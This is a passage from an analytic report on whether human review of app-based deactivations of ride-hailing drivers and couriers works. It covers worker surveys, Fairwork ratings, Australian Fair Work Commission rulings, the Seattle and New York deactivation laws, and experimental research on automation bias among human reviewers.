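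Other American surveys cover drivers' experiences of deactivation in more detail than the results of appeals. For *Fired by an App* (2023), the drivers' group Rideshare Drivers United and the legal advocacy organisation Asian Law Caucus surveyed 810 current and former Uber and Lyft drivers in California. Two-thirds had been deactivated, according to Asian Law Caucus, and many didn't know why it had happened or how to challenge it.

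The Californian survey included drivers who speak Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, which is useful because a written appeal is harder for someone who doesn't write English well. One driver, Eduardo Romero, said passengers had made false reports about him because of his accent. A reviewer who reads only the passenger's report would be unlikely to discover this.

*Driven Out By AI*, from the Action Center on Race and the Economy, surveyed 727 American drivers who had lost their accounts within the past five years, and it calls the appeals process "broken". Futurism reports that 85 per cent had received no warning, 15 per cent had been given no reason, and about two-thirds had fallen behind on their bills. Customer complaints were the most common cause of deactivation. Because every driver surveyed had lost an account, the survey can't show how common deactivation is.

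Campaigning organisations ran both surveys, and drivers with a grievance are more likely to hear about such surveys and take part, so the two-thirds figure from California is probably too high for drivers in general. The bias matters less for the finding that some drivers receive no reasons, since even 15 per cent of 727 is about 109 people who would not have known what to contest.

Human Rights Watch is more explicit about the limits of its evidence in *The Gig Trap* (2025). It interviewed 95 platform workers in 13 US states and surveyed 127 in Texas, but warns that the Texas results don't apply to other workers. The median worker in that survey earned $5.12 an hour after expenses. Someone who works 40 hours a week at that rate earns about $205 and probably can't save enough to wait two or three weeks for an appeal.

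There is less evidence on failed selfie checks in the UK. According to IAPP's *Former Uber driver takes legal action over facial-recognition software*, the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain counted at least 35 drivers who had lost access over alleged mistakes by the software, not including one who was suing. Uber rejected the claims and said drivers could choose a check by at least two human experts. The count shows that Manjang was not the only driver to complain, but without the total number of checks, it doesn't show how often the checks go wrong.

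### Which figures would show whether appeals work

Uber and Deliveroo's descriptions of their appeals processes give no figures on outcomes. A reinstatement rate alone would not show how many deactivations were wrong. Suppose a platform closes 2,000 accounts, 300 of the workers appeal, and 150 get their accounts back. The company could truthfully report that half of all appeals succeed, or that it reversed only 7.5 per cent of its decisions, but neither figure would show how many of the 1,700 workers who didn't appeal had a good case.

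To assess human review, outsiders would need at least these figures from each platform:

- **Deactivations and appeals, by reason.** If few workers accused of fraud appeal, they may be guilty, but they may also not know that they can appeal or what they would have to disprove.
- **Reinstatements, by reason.** Reopening an account after a driver uploads a new licence requires little judgement, while clearing someone of account sharing does.
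- **Time offline, including the slowest cases.** If 99 workers are suspended for one day and one for 139 days, the average is only 2.4 days. Uber's claim that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief could be true and still leave out someone like Manjang.
- **Appeals that reached a reviewer with the records and the power to reverse the decision.** This figure would have exposed the problem in Manjang's case, which Uber's support staff could otherwise have recorded as reviewed.
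- **Compensation for lost earnings.** Without it, even a worker who wins pays for the platform's mistake.

These figures would still leave out wrongful deactivations that nobody contests. To find them, a regulator could give independent reviewers access to the same records as the platform and have them re-examine a random sample of closed accounts, including those of workers who never appealed. If the reviewers would have reopened many more accounts than the platform did, the platform's own review is probably failing.

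## What do Fairwork's ratings show about appeals and human contact?

Outsiders can check whether a platform has an appeal procedure and whether workers can reach a person, even without seeing the platform's records. Fairwork, a research project of the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, checks both as part of its ratings of platforms in 38 countries. It scores each platform out of ten, with up to two points for each of five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Appeals fall under fair management.

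In Germany, only one of seven platforms showed in 2026 that its workers could effectively appeal, compared with two in 2025. Half of the platforms for online work showed this in 2025.

### What the fair management points require

A delivery or ride-hailing platform earns the first management point for "due process". Under Fairwork's *Location-based Platform Work Principles*, in force since 15 October 2024, it must meet four conditions:

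1. Workers can easily contact a human representative and effectively solve problems, and the platform responds within a reasonable time.
2. Workers can "meaningfully and effectively" appeal low ratings, missing payments, deactivations and other penalties.
3. Workers who no longer have access to the platform can still appeal a deactivation.
4. Workers suffer no disadvantage for raising concerns or appealing.

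The platform must also describe the contact channel and the appeal process in the contract and in its app or on its website. Access after a deactivation is essential, because a courier who can't log in can't use an appeal form inside the app.

These conditions concern human review rather than human decisions, so a platform could let software close an account and still earn the point. They mention a human reviewer only in a footnote, which says workers "should" be able to escalate an automated decision for "human mediation". Under Fairwork's general description of the principle, platforms should also tell workers the reasons for decisions, but none of the four conditions mentions reasons. Fairwork could treat them as implied, since a courier can hardly appeal meaningfully without knowing what she is accused of. The EU directive is stricter because it expressly requires both a human decision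 and written reasons.

The second management point is for equal treatment, and a platform can earn it only if it has the first. The platform needs an effective anti-discrimination policy and practical measures to promote equal opportunity. It must look for barriers that keep out under-represented groups, and it must reduce the risk that customers discriminate against workers. If algorithms influence pay or access to work, they must be transparent and not put disadvantaged groups at a further disadvantage.

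### How a platform earns a point

Fairwork's researchers first examine contracts, published policies and the app. They then ask the company's managers for evidence and interview workers, usually six to ten per platform. For its report on Germany, Fairwork (2025) conducted 48 interviews in Berlin with people who had worked for one of seven platforms for at least three months. The interviews also let the researchers see workers' contracts and the support screens in their apps.

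The national team proposes scores, and reviewers from other Fairwork teams then score the same evidence independently. They meet to agree on the final scores, and platforms may submit more evidence for points they were not awarded. Companies can also comment before publication.

Fairwork awards a point only if it has clear evidence that the platform meets the whole threshold. Fairwork's *FAQ* says that a missing point doesn't prove a breach. A platform without the due-process point may have no appeal procedure, a bad one, or a good one that it didn't document. For example, Uber scored zero in Germany in 2025, although it promises drivers in Italy and Ireland a human review.

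Like the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, Fairwork expects the company to prove its claims, so some platforms without the point may still have a working appeal procedure.

### Which platforms have the due-process point

| Round | Platforms rated | With the point | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online work, 2021 | 17 | 9 | |
| Germany, 2025 | 7 | 2 | Flink, Lieferando |
| Online work, 2025 | 16 | 8 | ComeUp, Creative Words, Elharefa, Fiverr, PeoplePerHour, SoyFreelancer, Terawork, Translated |
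| Germany, 2026 | 7 | 1 | Flink |

The other five platforms in both German rounds were Bolt, Helpling, Uber, Uber Eats and Wolt. Flink and Lieferando were the only two that mainly employed their couriers directly in 2025. Platforms in ride-hailing and much of food delivery relied on subcontractors, and no platform that did so earned any points.

Subcontracting makes it harder for workers to find the right person to appeal to. Couriers who worked for Wolt through subcontractors told Fairwork that they had to take problems such as deactivation to the subcontractor, and many said they had trouble communicating with it. Fairwork holds the platform responsible in such cases, so a platform can't earn the point by referring workers to someone else.

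Bolt objected that Fairwork's standards resemble those of formal employment and undervalue flexibility, which its drivers consistently name as their main reason for doing this work. That may be a fair criticism of some other principles, but it is a weak argument against the due-process point, because a driver who loses her account also loses the flexibility. The results for online work also show that a platform can earn the point without employing its workers.

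Online platforms offer work that people can do from anywhere, such as translation or labelling data for AI, and they usually treat workers as self-employed. Fairwork rates them under slightly different criteria. Fairwork (2025) gave the due-process point to half of the 16 platforms, but only ComeUp, Creative Words and Terawork also earned the point for equal treatment.

A platform can have an appeal procedure without showing that it meets most of Fairwork's other standards. PeoplePerHour earned only one point out of ten, for due process. Fairwork did not find enough evidence that it ensured payment for all completed work or had clear contract terms. Prolific, which recruits participants for academic research, earned both points for contracts and both for working conditions but none for management.

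None of the seven platforms in Fairwork's 2025 Thailand ratings scored above 2 out of 10, and press coverage listed by Fairwork includes the lack of effective appeal mechanisms among the main problems. Workers interviewed for the May 2023 UK report alleged dismissals without human intervention or a chance to appeal, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Fairwork analysis of working conditions for 12 digital platforms*. Fairwork advises against comparing a platform's scores across countries, because each national team adapts the criteria to local risks and standards.

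### Platforms rated more than once

The two latest German rounds are the easiest to compare, since they cover the same seven platforms and came after the last revision of the criteria. Flink kept its due-process point and gained the equal-treatment point, while Lieferando lost both.

Fairwork (2026) doesn't explain the loss in its summary of the results. Lieferando had four points in 2025, including one for clear contracts and one for workers' representation, and has none of them in the 2026 summary. It seems unlikely that its appeal procedure, contracts and representation all deteriorated separately within a year. A common cause is more plausible, perhaps the use of subcontractors or a lack of evidence from the company.

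By 2025 Lieferando had begun testing subcontractors in the Berlin district of Spandau, but the news came too late for Fairwork's assessment that year, which covered only couriers the company employed directly. In 2026 Fairwork reported that subcontracting in German food delivery was still growing and often left workers with poor access to appeals. If subcontracting explains the lost point, couriers whom Lieferando still employs may have the same appeal procedure as before.

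Lieferando's equal-treatment point in 2025 was questionable. The criteria require algorithms that determine access to work to be transparent, but in the same report Fairwork found too little evidence that Lieferando made its algorithms transparent. Many of its couriers complained about a lack of transparency, especially in shift scheduling. Fairwork justified the point by citing the company's anti-discrimination policies and its measures to promote diversity.

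Older German results are less informative. Brave New Europe's *Uber and FreeNow rated just 1 out of 10* gives Uber one point and Helpling two in the round published in March 2022. Each had one point fewer in 2025, but these totals don't show whether either company ever had the due-process point. Fairwork reports a decline across all five principles since its first two German rounds, but some platforms had left the market by 2025 and others had entered it.

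The Oxford Internet Institute's *Work in the Planetary Labour Market* (2021) reported that 9 of 17 online work platforms let workers formally appeal decisions such as rejected jobs and account suspensions. In 2025, 8 of 16 platforms received the point, almost the same share, though Fairwork had changed both the selection of platforms and the criteria.

In 2021, Fairwork required delivery and ride-hailing platforms to have a channel for contacting a human representative and a process for workers to "meaningfully appeal". Since October 2024, the channel must also be easily accessible and help workers solve problems effectively, and the appeal must be effective as well as meaningful. A platform with a slow procedure that rarely changed anything might therefore have passed the old test and failed the new one, even if its policy stayed the same.

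Fairwork answers that its principles have to keep up with research and with feedback from the people affected, and that all its national teams vote on revisions. The newer wording is better for judging appeals. To keep ratings comparable, Fairwork could score platforms under both versions in the first round after a revision.

### Changes after an assessment

Ratings can also influence the platforms. Fairwork's *Impact* reports that 88 companies have agreed to 443 changes after dealing with the project. Fair management accounts for 140 of them, more than any other principle and up from 98 in an earlier version of the page. But that category includes anti-discrimination policies as well as better appeals, so the number of improved appeal procedures is unknown. Fairwork also counts what companies have agreed to do, which they may not have done yet, and some might have made the same changes anyway.

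The clearest example is Creative Words, a translation platform. In 2023 it made 14 changes, including better access to appeals and more transparent management decisions, and became the first platform to score 10 out of 10. In the 2025 ratings of online work, its score was down to seven because it had lost both points for pay and one for representation. It kept both management points, so its improvement on appeals lasted through at least one later assessment.

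Elharefa, an Egyptian platform for a wide range of services, rose from one point in 2023 to eight in 2025 after it made 14 changes to its terms of service. It now has the due-process point, which it probably gained after 2023.

Elharefa and Terawork also gave workers the right to redo a job at least once if the client rejects it. This helps online workers, who may not be paid for rejected work, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether the client was right to reject the job. A translator whose work was correct from the start would have to do more work for the same fee.

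Fairwork can verify changes to terms of service relatively cheaply and easily. Fairwork's *How can we measure whether gig work is fair work?* reports that some companies have asked which policy changes would earn them more points. This is fine if the new policy works, but a company that mainly wants a better score has more reason to publish an appeals page than to give its reviewers more time, because the researchers can see the page.

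### Whether the point shows that appeals work

Suppose a platform answers every appeal within two days, always under an employee's name, but its staff can't see the evidence and reject 98 of 100 appeals. Its documents would look good. Fairwork requires appeals to be effective, so the platform shouldn't earn the point, but Fairwork would first have to discover the problem.

When Pa Edrissa Manjang appealed to Uber Eats, for example, his case never reached Uber's specialised appeals team. A researcher could not have known this from a description of the procedure.

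Interviews can uncover such cases, but a handful of interviews can easily miss them. If one in 20 of a platform's workers had ever appealed a deactivation, the chance of finding at least one of them among seven randomly chosen interviewees would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 per cent. Fairwork's chances may be lower, because it finds some interviewees by ordering rides or approaching couriers where they wait for work, and these people still have their accounts. But it also recruits through social media and personal referrals, and asks workers about colleagues' experiences, which should help it learn about people who have lost access.

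Seven interviews are also too few to establish how often appeals succeed. Even if all seven workers had appealed and three had won, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the platform's success rate would run from about 10 to 82 per cent. The 2025 sample for online work is much larger, with 776 workers in 100 countries, but it isn't representative either.

Fairwork uses interviews to learn whether problems exist and how policies work, not how common the problems are, and argues that this doesn't require a representative sample. This argument is convincing when the question is whether an appeal channel exists, because one deactivated courier with a screenshot of a dead link can disprove a company's claim. But whether appeals are effective depends largely on how often reviewers correct mistakes, which a few interviews can't show. Workers can also send Fairwork evidence anonymously after a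 rating appears, and it may reconsider the score. This allows people who have lost their accounts to be heard, if they know about Fairwork.

The other weakness of Fairwork's ratings is that companies choose what to disclose. When a company provides nothing, Fairwork relies on public documents and on workers. Companies with good appeals procedures can usually gain by cooperating, but a company with a bad one can submit its policy and leave out its results. Platforms rarely publish the reinstatement figures that would show the difference.

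Fairwork already has a model for requesting such figures. To earn the minimum-wage point, a platform that pays its workers must either have a documented policy that guarantees the wage or supply summary statistics. The 2021 version specified a table of workers' hours and earnings over three months. A similar table could cover appeals and their outcomes. Fairwork can't force a platform to fill it in, but it could withhold the due-process point from any that doesn't.

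## What have review laws outside the EU achieved?

Since February 2025, Australian drivers and couriers have been able to challenge a deactivation before the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. It has ordered platforms to reopen accounts and pay workers' lost earnings. Seattle and New York City have also passed laws against unfair deactivation, but Seattle can't yet enforce the most important parts of its law, and Uber and Lyft blocked New York's a few days before it was due to take effect.

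### Who can bring a claim in Australia

The Australian law protects "employee-like" workers. According to the law firm HR Legal (2025), these workers are not employees but have, for example, little control over how, when or where they work. The law covers them only if they have also worked through the platform regularly for at least six months.

The Australian Government's *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024* (2024), usually called the deactivation code, sets out the detailed rules. Paid work counts as regular if it averages 60 hours a month or is done on an average of three days a week. Waiting time doesn't count, so a courier who is online for 80 hours a month but spends 25 of them waiting for orders has only 55 paid hours. She would have to rely on the three-day test or persuade the Commission that her work was regular in some other way.

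Work before 26 August 2024 doesn't count towards the six-month rule either, according to FairWorkMate's *2025 FWC 1578* (2025), a summary of an early claim that failed on that rule. Business Chamber Queensland's *The human touch* (2026) reports another case, about a transcription service, which suggests that a business may not be a "digital labour platform" if people help to allocate the work. That fits a law aimed at automated management, but workers lose just as much income when a human dispatcher cuts them off.

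*Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making*, a Guardian article (Ittimani, 2026), reports that "dozens" of drivers had brought claims by April 2026. The true number may be higher. Uber driver Mohammad Shareef Hotak's claim, filed on 24 April 2025, is numbered UDE2025/53. If the Commission numbers these claims consecutively, it received 53 in the first two months. Even a few hundred would be a small number in a country where Uber has tens of thousands of drivers.

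### What the deactivation code requires

A platform that wants to deactivate a protected worker over her conduct or her capacity to do the work normally has to follow these steps:

1. It warns her in writing that she risks deactivation, and gives the reason.
2. If the problem continues or another arises, it sends a preliminary notice with enough information for a reasonable person to understand the reason.
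3. She can reply, and can ask to discuss the notice with a representative of the platform. A union official may help her, but a lawyer acting professionally may not.
4. A "human representative" of the platform must consider her reply, and the platform must make any further inquiries that the reply reasonably warrants.
5. The platform either restores her full access or ends it for a valid reason that it considers, on reasonable grounds, to be established.

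The platform can skip the warning in urgent cases, such as fraud or a danger to safety. It can also suspend the worker before it sends the preliminary notice, and the code doesn't require a person to make that decision. The human representative only has to consider the worker's reply, so if the worker doesn't reply, software could in principle carry out the whole process. The code is weaker in this respect than the EU directive, which requires a human decision. But the code is more specific about what the person must do, because the directive doesn't require anybody to listen to the worker before deciding.

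The code treats a platform as having reasonable grounds if a passenger's complaint would justify deactivation if true and the worker's reply doesn't adequately address it. This is fair only if the worker knows the details of the complaint. For example, a driver accused of speeding may have a dashcam recording of the trip, but can't know which recording to look for if told only that the complaint was about "unsafe driving".

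Platforms can avoid the code in cases of serious misconduct, because a deactivation for that reason isn't unfair under the Fair Work Act. Fair Work Commission records show that Uber used this defence against a driver named Al Hussein, whom it had removed for "sexually inappropriate behaviour", which he denied. But the code describes the exemption as covering serious misconduct by the worker, not a reasonable suspicion of it, so the platform may have to show that the misconduct happened.

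The Act also exempts certain short suspensions, so the courier with the failing phone might have no claim if she lost only a weekend's work. If the platform proposed to remove her permanently, she could explain the second phone to a person and, if that failed, go to the Commission.

### What the Commission has decided

In April 2026 Australia's Fair Work Commission ordered Uber Eats to reactivate a delivery rider whose customer rating had fallen below 85 per cent. People had handled his case, but the Commission found that they had concentrated on the rating and had not considered his view. It called this "illogical and arbitrary", Ittimani reports. The Commission went further than the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which could say only that Uber hadn't proved its employees' influence.

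The Commission had already considered a similar case in August 2025. According to FairWorkMate, the company had removed a courier called Rahul Kumar over a low rating, and the Commission was not satisfied that it had followed the code.

In May 2026 Commissioner Oanh Thi Tran ordered Uber to reinstate a driver whose account it had closed after complaints about dangerous driving and inappropriate behaviour. Information Age's *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving* reports that Uber's preliminary notice told him passengers had reported him for "multiple instances of discrimination". When he tried to find out more about some of the complaints, Uber's chatbot sent "nonsensical" replies. Uber closed his account two weeks after the notice. Tran found the notices too vague for him to answer properly and Uber's investigation inadequate.

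The Fair Work Commission can also order a platform to compensate a driver for lost pay. In *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), Uber had deactivated a driver on 8 April 2025 and later voluntarily restored his access. On 23 September the Commission's Full Bench nevertheless made a reactivation order and told the two sides to work out his lost pay. A platform therefore can't count on avoiding compensation by reopening an account once a worker has sued. In another case, FairWorkMate reports, Uber had to pay A$10,609.53 to a driver who was offline for about eight months. Uber had argued that he lost nothing because he also worked for Didi, a competitor.

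Uber wins some of these cases too. The Commission upheld the deactivation of a driver whom two passengers accused of asking for payment outside the app, as FairWorkMate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026) describes. The Commission also ruled against a driver with more than 16,000 trips after reports of substance abuse, and against an Uber Eats courier after three complaints about his driving. Uber sent the courier a preliminary notice on 22 October 2025 and removed him a week later, so a process that takes only a week can still comply.

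Two passengers complained that another driver had talked about conspiracy theories and had ChatGPT recite his medical history to them. After Uber told him about the complaint, he sent the company about 82 documents, and it then closed his account. The Commission ruled against him, finding that Uber had followed the code. He lost his appeal to the Full Bench, and in November 2026 the Federal Court dismissed his case and ordered him to pay Uber's costs. According to HeadTopics' *Judge Orders Uber Driver to Pay Costs After AI-Generated Appeal Dismissed*, the judge blamed a language model for the "quasi-legal nonsense" in his submissions.

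These rulings don't provide a success rate, because they leave out claims that the parties settled or the worker withdrew. They show that the Commission distinguishes between cases, and that platforms often lose over avoidable failings, such as giving too little detail, not reading the worker's reply or not keeping evidence. The code requires platforms to keep only the records they consider reasonably necessary to show compliance, but a platform with poor records may be unable to persuade the Commission.

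### Whether the law keeps dangerous drivers on the road

Uber argues that the Australian system endangers passengers. Its best example is a driver's reinstatement, which So (2026) reported in September in *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety*. Three passengers had complained within four months that the driver was speeding while using his phone, and one said he had been watching YouTube. Uber's records showed him driving at 93 km/h in a 60 zone, 89 in a 40 zone and 92 in an 80 zone.

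Commissioner Stephen Crawford ordered Uber to reinstate the driver, who denied all the allegations and pointed to a clean record over 6,000 trips. The three passengers who had complained didn't testify, and Uber hadn't supplied enough raw data to support its speed figures. Crawford thought it conceivable that all three had complained because they disliked the driver. He also found that Uber had given the driver too little detail about the allegations for him to respond.

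The ruling is uncomfortable because three separate complaints about similar behaviour are decent evidence, and few passengers will testify in a tribunal about a taxi ride. If Uber's speed figures are right, the driver was a danger to everyone on the road. But Uber was in a better position than anyone to prove them, and it could presumably have produced the location data without naming a passenger. Uber appealed and asked for the order to be put on hold.

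Uber has a stronger argument about the standard of proof. The test in the code is whether the platform has reasonable grounds, but Uber complains that commissioners expect it to prove that something happened. It raised this in its appeal over a driver with 16 allegations against him, apparently the man in Tran's ruling. Uber also had to compensate him for a year of lost pay. Its evidence included a passenger's photo showing a speed of 119 km/h in a 100 km/h zone, according to HeadTopics' *Uber appeals against order to reinstate driver after 16 misconduct allegations*. The code's wording supports Uber on the standard, but it doesn't excuse vague notices, and Uber's own policy in Maryland will require from January 2027 that a violation be more likely than not.

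Uber's earlier conduct also weakens its case. In January 2024 a passenger accused the driver in Tran's case of touching them without consent. Uber blocked his account, said it had carried out a review, and let him drive again. It showed the Commission no evidence of what the review involved. If he was too dangerous to reinstate in 2026, Uber should have been able to explain why it reinstated him after the earlier accusation.

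The code allows immediate suspension on safety grounds and lets a platform withhold information if disclosing it could endanger someone, so it was never as restrictive as some critics imply. In June 2026 the government amended the code so that platforms can describe allegations of sexual harassment in general terms, without details that would identify the passenger. This protects people who are afraid to complain, but an innocent driver will find such a general allegation very hard to answer. One solution would be to show the details only to the Commission, much as the EU Court of Justice proposed for trade secrets.

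Michael Kaine of the Transport Workers' Union, which represented the driver in Crawford's case, wants "proper human-led processes instead of algorithms". The Uber Eats case suggests that human-led processes aren't enough, since people made the mistake there. Neither side's examples settle the safety question. That would require figures on whether reinstated drivers have more accidents or complaints than other drivers with similar experience.

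Delivery companies in New York have made a similar argument. According to Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery workers continue push for deactivation protections* (2025), Wonder Group, which owns Grubhub, told the city that a bill to protect couriers carried "significant operational and safety risks". The safety argument is much weaker for a courier with a low rating than for a driver accused of assault.

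Platforms could also raise prices to cover the cost of reviews, but a rough calculation suggests that internal review alone needn't raise them much. Reviewing Foodinho's blocks and deactivations in Italy might take 21 hours of work a day. At an assumed €30 an hour, that comes to about €230,000 a year, or roughly €6 for each active rider. External review adds lawyers' fees and back pay, but only for workers who bring a claim.

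### Seattle's partly enforceable law

Seattle's deactivation ordinance took effect on 1 January 2025. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Deactivation Compliant*, it covers app-based workers who did at least a quarter of their work in the city over the past 180 days, or whose deactivation resulted from an incident there.

The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* explains that a company must tell workers what can lead to deactivation, and that its rules must be reasonably related to safe and efficient operations. Before most deactivations, the company must notify the worker and give her access to the records behind the decision. It must also have a procedure for challenging the decision. The right to the records would have helped Pa Edrissa Manjang, whom Uber Eats rejected over a selfie that its support staff couldn't see.

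Until 31 May 2027, however, the city can enforce only some of the procedural duties. An official can check whether a courier received a notice but can't investigate whether she deserved to lose her account. The city's enforcement record therefore can't yet show how many deactivations were wrong. From June 2027, Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *What Deactivation Rights can the Office of Labor Standards enforce?* lists much stronger rights:

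- The company must investigate fairly and objectively before it deactivates someone.
- It must show that a violation was more likely than not.
- It must apply its rules consistently, and the penalty must be proportionate.
- It can deactivate a worker immediately only for "egregious misconduct" or if the law requires it.

Uber sued Seattle over the ordinance in 2024, and Instacart's parent company joined the case. They argued that the ordinance was too vague and that its duty to inform workers about deactivation policies compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment. The day before the ordinance took effect, a federal judge refused to block it. The Ninth Circuit appeal court upheld her decision in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), with one judge dissenting in part. Courthouse News quotes the appeal court as saying that, "at its core", the ordinance regulates a business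 agreement between company and worker. The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, so it isn't a final judgment on the ordinance.

### New York City and the ILO convention

New York's council approved safeguards for ride-hailing drivers and delivery workers in December 2025 (amNewYork, *City Council approves 'unfair deactivations' safeguards for rideshare drivers, delivery workers*). Mayor Eric Adams vetoed the drivers' bill, and the council overrode the veto in January (Khafagy, 2026, *City Council Passes New Taxi Worker, Security Worker, and Street Vendor Safeguards*).

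New York City's Local Law 52 would allow large ride-hailing companies to deactivate drivers only for just cause or a genuine economic reason. Drivers would have the right to be told the reason, to appeal, and to take the company to court. The law was due to take effect on 28 July 2026. Uber sued in June and Lyft about a day later, according to the lawyer Jason Tenenbaum (2026). *Ride-hailing platforms block NYC's new driver deactivation protections* (Stephens, 2026) reports that the companies had blocked the law by 23 July.

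In New York, unlike in Seattle, the companies mainly argued that the city was unconstitutionally removing their contractual right to dismiss drivers at any time. American platforms may therefore find it easier to challenge rules on when they can remove workers than rules on what they must tell them. Seattle's stronger rights could face the same argument when they become enforceable in 2027.

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). The convention covers algorithmic management, and Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) notes that it applies to workers whatever their employment status. But ILO conventions bind only the countries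 that ratify them, and normally enter into force a year after the second ratification, so it is too early for Convention No. 193 to have changed how any platform handles an appeal.

### External and internal review compared

The directive and the two non-European laws now in force put their safeguards at different points in the process:

| | EU directive | Australia | Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior human decision | Required for every restriction, suspension or termination | A person must consider the worker's reply, if she sends one | Fair investigation first, enforceable by the city from June 2027 |
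| Reasons | In writing, by the day the decision takes effect | In writing, before and after the final decision | Notice and access to the supporting records |
| Independent reviewer | Not for the platform's review; other bodies under national law | The Fair Work Commission | City officials, for now on procedure only |
| Power to reinstate | The platform must correct infringements; otherwise depends on national law | The Commission can order reactivation and lost pay | The city can't yet judge whether a deactivation was justified |

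The directive should prevent more mistakes than Australia's law, because it applies to every worker when she would lose access. Australia's law is better at exposing bad reviews, because a platform has to explain to the Commission what the reviewer considered, and can't just assure the worker that somebody has looked at her case. The Australian drivers also sued for their accounts and pay, whereas the Amsterdam drivers spent years in court over the deactivation case and won mainly information.

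External review only helps workers who know about it, qualify and are prepared to argue with a large company. It is also slow. Hotak waited 168 days from his deactivation to the ruling on his remedies, and the driver in Tran's case was offline for almost a year. Back pay makes up for some of this, but it arrives long after the rent is due. To get back to work by Monday, the courier locked out on Saturday morning would still need a platform employee who can see the login records and reopen her account.

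## Why does human review become a formality?

An employee can have permission to reopen accounts and still approve nearly everything the software proposes. She may trust the software too much, have too little time or information, or work under rules and incentives that favour keeping accounts closed. These problems affect both employees who decide before a deactivation and those who review it afterwards. Outsiders can rarely observe platforms' reviewers, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in other fields, such as criminal justice, medicine and recruitment.

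### Trust in the software

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on software and discount information that contradicts it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three fictional criminal cases in which witness statements pointed to either guilt or innocence. In the last case, a supposed AI system suggested the opposite. Of the people who gave their own judgment before seeing this advice, 66.2 per cent were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw the advice first.

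Judging the case before seeing the advice protected people only briefly. Once they saw the wrong advice and had to confirm or change their answer, only 43.2 per cent chose the right one, which was not significantly better than the 34.2 per cent in the other group. Only 25 of the 150 accepted the wrong advice outright, but 67 moved to a "medium" probability of guilt. A platform's reviewer may hesitate in the same way, leaving a suspended courier offline in the meantime.

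Hiding the software's advice can also make reviewers less accurate. In the other two cases, where the advice was correct, 63.2 per cent of those who saw it first judged both correctly, compared with 35.1 per cent of those who hadn't seen it yet.

Professionals can reject an AI's advice often and still be no more likely to reject it when it discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy choose between pairs of applicants. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. But they were as likely to follow an AI that favoured men and Germans as one that ignored gender and nationality.

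*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment in which only some of the 292 participants could adjust an algorithm's predictions. Those who could were less likely to intervene when the predictions were least accurate, so their involvement made the results worse. For a deactivated courier, whether the reviewer disagrees with the software when it is wrong matters more than how often the reviewer disagrees.

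Automation bias may be weaker outside the laboratory. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers with no stake in the task, whereas the other four studies, which didn't find it, all used experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Still, physicians in one study caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

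Platform reviewers probably fall somewhere between these groups. They do the work every day, but they may not have a physician's training or the independence of a judge, who doesn't need a manager's approval to disagree with a risk score. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations only 70 per cent of the time.

### Too many cases and too little time

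A platform that gives reviewers three minutes a case has in effect decided that they won't talk to workers. At that pace, one reviewer handles 160 cases in eight hours without a break. Three minutes may be enough to compare two photos, but not to ask a courier about a second phone, wait for her answer and check it.

In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure didn't make participants follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors more severe. The researchers suspect that the way they simulated time pressure may partly explain this, and a short experiment can hardly reproduce months of daily quotas.

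A small amount of extra work can also discourage corrections. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. Those with the extra task missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66.

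High overall accuracy doesn't help an honest worker whose case is among the missed errors. A reviewer who can confirm a deactivation with one click but must write a justification to reopen an account has a reason to confirm when in doubt. A platform could correct this by requiring a written reason for either decision.

Giving reviewers more time would probably help, though the evidence is mixed. After adjusting for other differences, Beck and colleagues found that people who took longer missed fewer errors. Without that adjustment, the correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero, probably because some cases were hard however long people looked at them.

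### Missing information and rigid rules

Participants in the same experiment corrected 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions. Platform reviewers face a similar difficulty. They can easily notice that a flag names the wrong account, but if they see only the data that produced the flag, those data will usually seem to confirm it. The login records, for example, correctly show that two phones were online but not that one of them was failing.

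People can add more when they know something the software doesn't. *Man and machine* describes a study in which some judges made better decisions than the algorithm. A model that included additional information predicted these judges' decisions better, which suggests that they were using it. The same information didn't help predict the decisions of judges who did worse than the algorithm. A reviewer therefore needs both access to extra information and the skill to use it. For a platform, the easiest source of such information is usually the worker, as with the Uber driver who had an interview.

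Even a well-informed reviewer can do little if the protocol has already determined the answer. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes a paradox in which organisations involve people for their discretion and then treat their work as another encoded procedure. Uber Eats deactivated Pa Edrissa Manjang's account under its "McFly" rule, which required one failed identity check and four suspicious logins. If an employee's only task had been to check that both conditions were met, she would have had to confirm the deactivation, however good his explanation.

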